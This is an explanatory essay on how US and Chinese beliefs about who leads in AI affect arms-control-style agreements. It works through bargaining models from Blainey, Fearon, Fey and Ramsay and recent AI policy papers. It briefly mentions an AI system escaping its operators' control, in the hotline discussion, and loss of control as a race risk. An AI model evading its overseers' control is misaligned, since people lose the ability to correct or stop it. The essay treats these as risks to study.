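# How Rival States' Beliefs About Who Leads in AI Affect Cooperation Between Them

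## What a lead in AI is and what rival states could agree on

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers want the two countries to limit it together. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that would greatly outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking and that its makers might fail to control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing ASI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a moratorium in one country would hand "an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts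 from this dispute. An agreement that binds both countries would answer the objection to one stopping alone. But each government would still have to decide whether it prefers the agreement to continuing the race, and that depends partly on who it thinks would win.

One simple claim is that rivals find it hard to agree when both believe they are ahead, because each thinks it would be giving up a victory. By the same reasoning, agreement is easy when both believe they are behind or roughly even, because a deal spares each a defeat it has reason to fear.

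The claim covers three cases: both states believe they are ahead, both believe they are behind, or both believe they are even. It does not apply when they agree that one of them leads. A state's "belief" here means what the officials who would sign or refuse a deal believe, though those officials may disagree among themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, about a delegation's visit in late 2025, describes something like the first case, under a headline saying that both countries think they have the advantage. But much of the Chinese confidence it describes came from control of rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets, and had little to do with AI.

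Writers disagree most about rivals who think they are even. Semafor's *Why the US may have to sue for economic peace with China* is hopeful. It argues that the two countries are so evenly matched that Washington may prefer cooperation, including in advanced technology, to a long fight. A LawAI commentary reaches a similar conclusion from risk aversion, reasoning that states that dread permanent domination by the other should be less willing to race "the closer the finish looks".

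Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They model a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. In their model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety can then decide who wins. Only a strong enough fear of catastrophe overrides that temptation. The American AI company Anthropic also thinks a close race is bad for cooperation. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, and that governments in a close race could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it also uses the paper to call for tighter limits on the chips that reach its Chinese competitors. The argument about regulation is still reasonable, and it is a problem for the easy half of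 the claim.

### What a lead consists of

A lead is how far one state's AI capability is ahead of its rival's, usually given in months or as a gap on a test. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two powers, distinguishes several measures of a lead. The capability gap is the distance between the two sides' best systems on some scale. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

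How far a follower trails the leader can differ a good deal from how long it would take to catch up if the leader halted. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months, because 81 percent of its progress at the outset comes from absorbing the leader's existing discoveries, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. Gan takes both figures from a published scenario, so they are assumptions, not evidence of how fast China would catch up. Still, a government that hears it is six months ahead does not yet know how long it could pause before losing its lead.

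A claim that one state is ahead should also specify what it is ahead in. Most public argument is about which state has the best model. Even on that measure, estimates vary. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, remarked in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the American lead is three, six or eighteen months depending on whom you ask.

A state can be close to its rival in models but far behind in the chips it needs to make the next ones. Chips supply the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train models, run the experiments that improve them and serve customers. Anthropic describes China as a few months behind in models and much further behind in compute. Edelman thinks China is ahead in electricity, which data centres consume in large quantities, because it has more spare capacity on its grid and more generation on the way.

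Adoption, meaning how widely firms, public services and ordinary people use AI, is harder to measure. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, collects conflicting surveys. One from July 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, while Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. The surveys count different things, and the two governments may too. Kyle Chan, who appeared with Edelman, said that American developers are preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task a person can, whereas China mostly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. If he is right, each state could correctly call itself ahead on the measure it cares about.

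Military use is the last dimension and the least visible from outside. Anthropic expects that a state could field a new model's abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. If so, a lead in models would become a military lead almost at once, though a military that was slower to field the same model would gain less from it.

### Why the expected prize matters

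A six-month lead gives only a temporary advantage in an ordinary industry, but it could be worth more in AI, depending on how the technology develops. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Sullivan and Feldman write that even a narrow lead could prove decisive if progress leads to superintelligence. If AI turns out to be impressive but uneven, with limits that hold for a while, spreading it through the economy matters more than being first. They also consider how easily a rival can copy a breakthrough. If copying is hard and both states are racing, a mutual restraint agreement is conceivable but fragile, because either state could gain so much by breaking it. Sullivan and Feldman are somewhat more hopeful about an agreement if copying is easy, because both governments would see the danger of the technology reaching terrorists and rogue states.

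Roussel and colleagues model this idea as the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Lowering it widens the range of conditions under which a mutual pause is stable. So two governments could agree about who is ahead and still disagree about a treaty, if one thinks the winner will dominate the world and the other thinks it will only export more for a decade.

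The grimmest assessments of what a lead in AI is worth come from people who think about war. LawAI warns that a state that falls behind could face annihilation if it had to fight an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces, and therefore has a strong incentive to attack before the race is over. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a well-known argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres rather than let it build ASI alone.

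In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the stakes are so high between nuclear powers. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal, against a defender who can use decoys, randomise and keep systems off any network. He thinks AGI will provide neither that capability nor a perfect defence, so even a far richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a nuclear rival. This seems to me the strongest available objection to overstated claims about "decisive" leads, though it rules out only conquest, and the leader could still subordinate the runner-up economically or politically.

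Others question whether there is a finish line. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. A contributor to the White House's AI Action Plan, writing in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, compares the two countries to ships sailing for a destination neither can see. He still suspects it is better to arrive first.

### Agreements in order of what they cost the leader

"Agreement" can mean anything from a telephone line to a halt in development, and the leader gives up very different amounts.

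The leading state gives up the least by agreeing to an incident hotline. Each government promises to call the other when something urgent happens, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control. When the leader calls, it admits that it has a problem but reveals little about how its models work.

Exchanging testing methods requires the leader to give up slightly more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a standing dialogue in which the two sides explain, without negotiating, how they assess and reduce particular risks. Tsinghua University CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes an unofficial version, years of quiet meetings between Chinese and American experts on subjects from shared terminology to loss of control. Official talks have gone less well. At Geneva in 2024, according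 to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. The talks themselves required the US to give up almost nothing, but lifting the controls would have meant giving up part of its lead.

Shared safety rules go further, because they can delay a product. If both states required the same tests before any release, the state at the frontier would meet each new danger first and do most of the waiting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how all the major players tend to profess support for responsible AI while the race gives them a reason to put off concrete constraints. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so checking compliance would mean looking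 into a rival's military and commercial secrets. They would settle for standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones.

The leader gives up the most under a verified slowdown or limit, though how much depends on the design. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the compute that a developer may use to train a model. Progress would continue through better data and algorithms, but a state with more chips could no longer use all of them to train a bigger model. In Gan's version, both sides stop improving their models but continue safety research, which in theory keeps the leader's lead intact. Plan A, a more demanding proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China slow down and open their research to each other. Other countries would catch up as a result, which the plan's proponents want. In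 an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the proponents put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the two powers lead a coalition that stops advances towards ASI, and each could verify the other's compliance for itself.

Freezing the gap between leader and follower becomes less safe the longer a pause lasts, because chips keep accumulating and a follower that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Evenly matched rivals may therefore agree to a pause more easily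 but have more trouble policing it.

A state that is sure of winning has an obvious reason to refuse a cap but no such reason to refuse a hotline, since an accident in the other country could hurt it whoever is ahead. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* attributes the conflict of interest to relative gains and the distribution of power, and agreements like hotlines barely affect either. The claim that beliefs about who leads affect cooperation should therefore apply most strongly to caps and slowdowns, and a new hotline is weak evidence for or against it.

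### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

A claim to be ahead in AI describes only the current gap. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty also needs to judge whether that gap is growing or shrinking. According to Chan, American export controls slow Chinese developers now but also push China to build its own chip industry. An American official who accepts both points could believe the United States has a comfortable lead and still expect it to shrink, while a Chinese official could accept that China is behind and see no reason to make concessions this year.

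A state's perceived chance of winning, or *p*, is the probability it gives to coming out ahead if the two sides make no agreement. It depends on how the state sees today's gap and the trend, and on how much it thinks luck is involved. A state can be ahead and still put *p* at only 0.5 because it thinks the decisive breakthrough could happen anywhere. If two rivals each put their own *p* at 0.7, at least one is too confident, since they cannot both be 70 percent likely to beat the other.

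A state compares a proposed deal with its race payoff, meaning what it expects to get if there is no agreement. That payoff depends on more than *p*. It includes the value of winning, the value of coming second, how likely each is, and the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both states. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races, and they allow the damage to exceed anything the winner could gain. A government can therefore be confident of winning and still prefer a pause, while another that thinks its chances are poor may race anyway because it does not believe the race risks catastrophe.

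All of these are first-order beliefs, about the race itself. A second-order belief is what one state thinks the other believes about who is ahead. These beliefs matter because each side is trying to predict what the other will do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to ASI as a trust dilemma, a game in which both players prefer mutual restraint and each will hold back if it is confident that the other will. An American government that thinks Beijing expects to win will struggle to be confident of Chinese restraint, whatever Beijing really expects. A mistaken belief that the other side is racing can also become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing at present, may feel compelled to start if the idea that there is a race takes hold.

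Two states have an accurate mutual appraisal when both hold correct beliefs about the lead and each knows that the other does. It is not enough for them to agree about who leads. Suppose the United States and China both correctly believe that the United States leads, but American negotiators think that China believes itself ahead. They will expect China to reject any terms that reflect the real gap, and may never offer the terms that China would have accepted.

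## How a state's belief about its lead sets the terms it will accept

A government that expects to do well without an agreement will ask for more before it signs one. Historians and political scientists developed this idea for war, where the alternative to a deal is fighting. It also applies to AI with a few changes, some of which alter the result.

### Why rivals fight when they could settle

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey compares diplomats to merchants. Each state has a minimum it will accept for making a concession and a maximum it will give to get one. Both depend on how strong the state thinks it is. If two rivals overrate themselves, each demands more than the other will give, and diplomacy breaks down. War then shows whose estimate was wrong. Blainey calls war "a dispute about the measurement of power" and thinks leaders' beliefs about the balance of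 power matter more than the balance itself.

This led him to reject the old view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. Two evenly matched states can each believe they are the stronger, but after one has crushed the other, both know which is stronger, even if they still disagree about the margin. The War of the Austrian Succession ended inconclusively in 1748, and a general war broke out eight years later. Britain and France made peace in 1802 without having settled which was stronger, and the peace lasted little more than a year. Napoleon's final defeat in 1815 settled the question, and Europe then had one of its longest periods of peace.

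Blainey's history supports half of the simple claim, that rivals who both think they are ahead will struggle to agree. The claim leaves out the case where rivals agree on which of them leads. Blainey would expect those rivals to reach a settlement that favours the leader.

Kirkus Reviews described Blainey's book in 1973 as a study of every international war since 1700, but a study of wars cannot show how often rivals misjudged each other and stayed at peace anyway. "Decisive" can also be interpreted differently. Blainey lists the First World War among the most decisive wars of three centuries, while Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*, an admiring review of the 2025 edition, calls Germany's defeat in that war indecisive and counts the Second World War as further proof of Blainey's rule. If people can classify a war by how long the peace lasted afterwards, that war does not test the rule.

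Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made the argument more exact. War harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree on the eventual outcome beforehand. Fearon asked why they fight instead. Each government must expect to gain more from fighting than from any deal the other would accept, not just expect to gain something.

In his model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth a total of 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting and will accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − c_B, so it will accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Both states prefer any deal between those two limits to fighting. These deals make up the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

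In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree how, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both gain from any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. If each is instead certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Milder overconfidence narrows the range of splits that both would accept but doesn't always eliminate it.

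Fearon assumed that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states, and that they can divide what is at stake. He defended the last assumption by pointing out that states can add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that Mafia bosses have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. He also doubted that fully rational leaders could disagree about their chances unless one knew something the other did not. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later critique, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether any particular war breaks out depends partly on chance, and overconfidence would make a breakdown possible but not certain.

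### The same arithmetic for an AI race

The following version for AI is only an illustration with invented numbers. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. The race has probability *d* of ending in a disaster that ruins both states, which is also worth 0. If state *i* believes it has a chance p_i of winning when there is no disaster, its expected payoff from racing is (1 − d)p_i.

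The main change from Fearon's model is that a shared danger replaces the separate costs of war. A deal avoids that danger and divides the full value of 1, so A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − x. A accepts if x is at least (1 − d)p_A. B accepts if 1 − x is at least (1 − d)p_B. Some value of x satisfies both only if

(1 − d)(p_A + p_B) ≤ 1.

With the danger at 0.2, each state's race payoff is 0.8 times its perceived chance of winning:

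| Perceived chances, A and B | Sum of race payoffs | Share A could get in a deal | Is an equal deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.12 | none | no |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.48 to 0.52 | yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 | yes |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.76 | yes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.76 | no |

When both states put their chances of winning the race at 0.7, each wants at least 0.56 of the total, so no division can satisfy both. At 0.5 each, they can agree fairly easily. At 0.3 each, almost any division would satisfy both, because both expect to do badly in the race. The simple claim holds in all three cases.

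In the row with 0.6 and 0.6, the states are also overconfident. Their perceived chances add up to more than 1, which is called mutual optimism. (Mutual pessimism means that they add up to less than 1.) A deal still exists because both states would give up something to avoid the danger. With *d* at 0.2, no deal is possible once the perceived chances add up to more than 1.25.

In the last row, both states believe A has a 70 percent chance of winning. The payoffs they expect from racing add up to 0.80, as they do between equals, so there is just as much room for agreement. But a deal both would accept has to give A between 0.56 and 0.76 of the prize. A would refuse an equal deal because half the prize is less than it expects from racing. Both states would accept an equal deal only if each put its own chance of winning at 62.5 percent or lower.

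If two states agree on the odds, they can reach some deal, which can be an equal one if they are nearly level. Parity helps with a matched pause or a joint project, which is usually what people have in mind when they say it helps cooperation. For agreements in general, it matters more that the two sides' estimates are compatible.

Agreeing about who leads may not be enough for a deal. Suppose A thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while B admits it is behind but still gives itself 40 percent. Their race payoffs are 0.72 and 0.32, which add up to 1.04, so there is no deal. Something similar happens in wars. According to Simon & Schuster, the publisher of the latest edition of Blainey's book, in some wars one state expected to win while its rival expected only to avoid defeat.

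Unequal deals may also be harder to reach than the table suggests. A leader could keep its position while the follower received something else of value, such as access to chips or markets, which is the kind of linkage Fearon had in mind. But he noted that domestic politics can rule out a compromise that would work on paper. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, nobody suggested that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. A government willing to accept 0.3 of the prize in private might lose power if it announced the deal.

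In Blainey's account, rivals at war learn who is stronger by fighting, and then they make peace. But states in an AI race would learn who had been right about who was ahead too late to bargain if the winner gained lasting dominance or the race ended in disaster.

### Doubt about the danger raises the price too

The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous the race is. If A puts the danger at d_A and B puts it at d_B, a deal exists only if (1 − d_A)p_A + (1 − d_B)p_B is at most 1.

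The two states that each put their chance at 0.6 have a narrow range of possible deals while both put the danger at 20 percent. If B's officials then lower their estimate to 10 percent, B's race payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.54. The two states' race payoffs now sum to 1.02, so no deal is left, even though neither state has changed its mind about who is ahead.

Doubting the danger of a race leads a state to demand better terms, just as confidence in winning does. A state that gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning and puts the danger at 20 percent has a race payoff of 0.56. So does a state that gives itself a 56 percent chance and thinks the danger is imaginary. Both would refuse an equal deal, and an outsider could not tell from the refusal which belief was responsible. Failed talks are therefore not enough to show that beliefs about the lead were the cause, since leaders may simply not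 have taken the risk seriously.

Doubt about the danger cannot rule out every deal by itself, though. If the two states' perceived chances of winning add up to 1, their payoffs from racing cannot add up to more than 1, even if both governments dismiss the danger completely. In that extreme case, the only division both would accept is the one that matches the odds, and neither gains anything by accepting it. Doubt can more easily rule out an equal division. A state that correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.6 would accept an equal division if it believed the danger was 20 percent, but refuse if it believed the danger was 10 percent.

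The illustration also treats disaster as no worse than defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* does the same in one of its examples. That example assumes states care most about their own survival, so being at a rival's mercy is already the worst case. But the paper also quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought disaster was worse. He considered the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, and said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk the end of humanity.

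If disaster is worth −L instead of 0, the race payoff becomes (1 − d)p − dL. For the two states that each put their chance at 0.7 and found no deal, an L of 0.3 lowers the sum of their payoffs from 1.12 to 1, and any larger L opens a range of deals both would accept. So even these very confident rivals can find a deal if the gap between losing and disaster is a third as large as the gap between winning and losing. Mutual optimism is a serious obstacle mainly for governments that see little difference between disaster and defeat, or that put the chance of disaster very low.

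Danger also creates room for agreement in other models. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of games published by the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) concludes that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. It is harder to establish what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the spread of government safety institutes. In one 2023 poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. These examples show that the subject has become respectable, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a negotiator in Washington or Beijing would expect, and many of them come from the United States and Britain.

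### Does a close race make states readier to stop?

Goldstein and Salib make the argument from risk aversion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). They wrote it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 and prompted calls for the United States to race harder.

One thought experiment involves a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, may reasonably run. Two runners who start level should cancel the race if they can, because each has a large chance of losing and a risk-averse person will not accept a large chance of death for money. By the same reasoning, the United States and China should be less willing to race when they are close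 in AI.

This is right about the leader but not about the state that is catching up. Suppose the true chances of winning move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, and both sides know it. With the danger at 0.2, the leader's race payoff falls from 0.72 to 0.40, so the leader becomes easier to satisfy. The follower's payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.40, so the follower asks for more than before. Because the total stays at 0.80, parity in this example moves the possible deals to the middle, where an equal one can work, without creating more room for agreement. That suits Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory in which the two countries would share profits and control equally.

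Their assumption that states dislike risk favors agreement more than parity does. Fearon showed that risk aversion widens the bargaining range, and that a range would exist even if war did no harm to either side. Suppose that each state values a share *x* of the prize at √x, so that half the prize is worth about 71 percent as much to it as the whole. The states that each put their chance of winning at 0.7 would now accept an equal deal, since 0.71 is more than the 0.56 they expect from racing. Each would accept it as long as it put its chance below about 0.88. If leaders are this cautious, they do not need to be level, or even realistic about their chances, to agree. Fearon thought it plausible that most leaders dislike such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception. Nobody has measured how cautious today's leaders would be about AI.

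Goldstein and Salib offer a second argument for readers who object that an AI race has no finishing line. They suppose that the rewards of a lead grow faster than the lead, which they call "momentum". A country whose AI is 5 percent better might gain an extra 5 percent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. A state well ahead therefore has good reason to press on, whereas two evenly matched states gain very little from their first steps and can easily cancel out each other's efforts.

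This implies that effort near a tie is worth little, which does not fit well with the footrace. There the outcome jumps from death to $50 million at a single line, so a little extra speed is worth a great deal when the runners are level. Roussel and colleagues use a formula of that kind. In their example where both states are fairly sure that ASI is possible, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if the two are level. A state that already has a 90 percent chance raises it only to 98 percent. Which view is right depends on whether AI brings power gradually or all at once, which is still an open question. Even with momentum, a government that thought ahead would value the first step more than Goldstein and Salib allow, because that step brings the bigger gains closer.

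Their argument also depends on cancellation being a real option. They acknowledge that if winning and losing were the only possibilities, runners who are level should "run like mad". To address each government's worry that the other is racing in secret, they propose keeping the joint laboratory at the frontier and monitoring only the most powerful systems elsewhere. If monitoring failed, parity would give each side a strong reason to race.

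The two governments would also have to believe that they were level. Goldstein and Salib had doubts about this in their own example, noting that OpenAI had already announced a stronger model than o1 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw r1 as ordinary catching up. Others saw r1 as proof that China had drawn level. Blainey's concern applies here, because the evidence most easily lets each side think it is slightly ahead when the race is close. If each side's true figure is 0.5 but each believes its own is 0.7, they get no benefit from being level.

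### The Manhattan Trap when winning is worth something

*The Manhattan Trap* gets a much more hopeful result than the illustration, mainly because of what it assumes about winning. Its payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table has those last two the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

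These payoffs make the race a trust dilemma that is easy to solve. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine. The paper concludes that verification could work even if it is far from perfect, since a state needs only moderate confidence in its rival.

This calculation does not include the states' chances of winning. The paper lists war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as dangers so serious that even the winner does badly. Suppose instead that a government is confident of winning safely, and values racing alone at 6 and racing against its rival at 4. It would still prefer mutual restraint, but it would now hold back only if it thought its rival at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If it valued racing alone at more than 10,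 it would race whatever it expected the rival to do. When both sides value racing alone that highly, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races although both would be better off if neither did.

Which game applies therefore depends largely on the numbers one chooses. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, includes sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of doom. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, is named after the gloomier game, though Roussel and colleagues describe the RAND model as allowing either game.

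The illustration used earlier is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that raced alone would win unless disaster struck, so its expected payoff would be 0.8, compared with 0.5 from an equal deal. *The Manhattan Trap* avoids this dilemma by assuming that states want security more than dominance. Both states can be secure at once, so there is no fixed prize to divide, and restraint gives each of them nearly everything it wants. If a deal were worth 0.8 to each side, two states that each believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning would both accept it, because they would expect only 0.56 from racing. They might still cheat if they valued winning alone as highly as the deal. Overconfidence does the most damage between governments that want to come first for its own sake.

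For a state that cares only about survival, a large lead can be a reason to hold back. In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if it holds off, which it considers as bad as losing control. If American officials thought China was so far behind that the chance was only 5 percent, holding off would be safer, even without a treaty. Confidence makes a state less afraid in this example, rather than more demanding as in the bargaining model, which is closer to Anthropic's view that talks go best when the United States is well ahead.

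A trailing state that overrates its chances may refuse a treaty, but it also has less reason to start a war. The paper argues that a nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres if it expected to lose the race, and that believing it might still win is one of the few things that could stop it. But the paper also points out that in a race this close, both sides would put almost everything into building ASI and leave no margin for safety.

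### The moratorium model when the two sides disagree

Roussel and colleagues do include the chance of winning, which follows from the size of the gap between the two states. Both states know that size. Unusually, in their model a mutual pause means that both states switch to the safest approach and one of them still wins later, with the same odds as if both had raced.

Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, however large the gap between them, because the leader keeps its advantage, the follower keeps its chance of winning, and neither faces disaster. But either state can gain by racing while the other pauses, so a state will keep to the pause only if it thinks disaster would be bad enough. The paper measures the harm from disaster, *C*, relative to the value of winning safely.

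In the paper's case of well-informed rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with its usual 15 percent risk of disaster, the appendix formula implies that a state will keep to a mutual pause if *C* is at least 5.18 times its own chance of losing, minus 1. For level rivals the threshold is 1.59. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and the follower 30 percent, the leader's threshold falls to 0.55 and the follower's rises to 2.63. The follower gains more from cheating, because racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 66 percent.

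A pause lasts only if both states keep to it, so the higher of their two thresholds must be met. That higher threshold is lowest when the rivals are level. The paper warns that parity is dangerous, and level rivals do race if they expect each other to, unless *C* is above 8.87. But if each trusts the other to pause, a pause is easier to sustain between equals than between a leader and a follower, according to the paper's own formula. This supports the easy half of the simple claim more than the paper's summary suggests.

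If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold for level rivals falls to 0.81. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI also lowers the threshold, to 0.76 in the paper's second case.

Roussel and colleagues leave mistaken beliefs to future work, but they conjecture that more uncertainty about the gap would make a pause stable in more cases. Their formula can be used to test a slightly different case, in which each state has its own belief about its chances. If both states think they have a 70 percent chance, both thresholds are 0.55, so two overconfident rivals are *more* willing to keep to a pause than two realistic ones. If both think they have a 30 percent chance, both thresholds are 2.63, and a pause is harder to sustain. These results reverse the simple claim that more confident states are less willing to pause.

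Overconfident states can agree to a pause because it leaves undecided who will win. In the bargaining illustration, a deal divides the prize, and overconfident states cannot both get the share they want. In the moratorium model, the pause postpones the contest and makes it safer, and each overconfident state can accept the delay because it expects to win afterwards. A cap that removed the leader's advantage would not appeal to them in this way. Neither would a pause that let the follower catch up, which Gan's work suggests is a real possibility if the pause lasts for years.

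Second-order beliefs can still make such a pause fail. Suppose *C* is 1 and both states privately give themselves a 70 percent chance. Each is willing to keep to the pause. But if each assumes that its rival knows itself to be behind, it will put the rival's threshold at 2.63 and expect the rival to cheat. A state with a 70 percent chance that expects its rival to race will race too, unless *C* is above 4.92. So both race, although each would have kept to the pause if it had known how confident the other was.

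## How two rivals can both believe they are ahead

Two rivals cannot both be ahead on the same measure, so if both believe they are, at least one is wrong. A rival that turns down a reasonable deal presumably expects to do better without it, and may know something the other doesn't. The refusal therefore gives the other side a reason to doubt its own estimate. Such doubts should bring the two estimates closer together until some deal becomes possible. Political scientists disagree about why this might not happen, and much depends on whether one side can start the contest without the other's consent.

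### Why neither side can take the other's word

Each government knows things about its own AI programme that its rival does not. American officials can ask American companies about unreleased models, and Chinese officials can do the same with Chinese companies. Two sensible governments can disagree about who is ahead because each has seen only part of the evidence. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing their evidence. According to Fearon, they don't because each side also gains by misstating what it knows.

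A state that wants concessions gains by exaggerating its strength, as Nikita Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. But if weak states claim to be strong, a strong state cannot prove its strength just by saying so.

A state gains by hiding its strength when its rival could copy or counter it. A developer that demonstrates a better training method may help its competitors copy it. A government that reveals how close it is to a breakthrough may provoke espionage, tighter export controls or sabotage. So a rival can learn little from a state's boasts or silence, because a state that is behind may boast and one that is ahead may stay quiet.

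### The case that rational rivals cannot both stay confident

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) accept that states have private information but prove from several premises that it cannot lead rational states to fight out of mutual optimism.

Both states start with a common prior, meaning that before either receives any private reports, they hold the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is. Only different information can therefore make them disagree later. Each state then draws every conclusion that its information allows. When war is about to happen, that fact is common knowledge, meaning that both states know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each can therefore work out what the other's willingness to fight implies about the other's private reports.

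The remaining premises are that both states lose something in a war, that war happens only if both stand firm, and that either state can choose a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement are the same whichever state backs down.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the argument with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1. Neither wins or loses in a tie, but both pay a small fee whatever the result. If either declines to play, nobody wins or loses anything.

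Alice rolls a 4. If she thinks only about her own die, she should play, because she would beat three of Bob's possible numbers and lose to two. Bob would reason in the same way, so a quarter of the time both would have at least a 4 and both would want to play. But Alice can work out that Bob agrees only with a 4 or more. Against those numbers her 4 can tie at best, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 too, so anyone who agrees must have a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then tie at best, so they should also decline with a 5. If both agree only with a 6, they always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays.

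The proof for war works in a similar way. Fey and Ramsay show that, across all the situations in which the two states would fight, each must on average expect more from fighting than from settling. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, as do their shares of a settlement. Since both suffer losses in a fight, they cannot both do better on average by fighting than by settling.

The idea goes back to a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be the same, so the two cannot "agree to disagree." Economists used similar reasoning to show that two rational people should not bet against each other merely because they have different information.

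Leaders do not have to be perfectly rational for the result to hold. Fey and Ramsay show that it still holds when leaders are inattentive in some ways or refuse to hear some bad news. It fails if a leader rules out the true situation, for instance by dismissing any possibility of defeat when defeat is certain. It can also fail if the two sides start with different prior beliefs.

Naval battles in the age of sail offer a rough test, because an admiral who disliked the odds could often sail away. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) reports findings by David Lindsey, who studied all British battles between squadrons from 1650 to 1833. He reasoned that the fleets' visible strength should predict the winner when only one side could leave, but not nearly as well when both could, since a plainly weaker fleet would have gone. He found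 that visible strength was much less predictive when both could leave.

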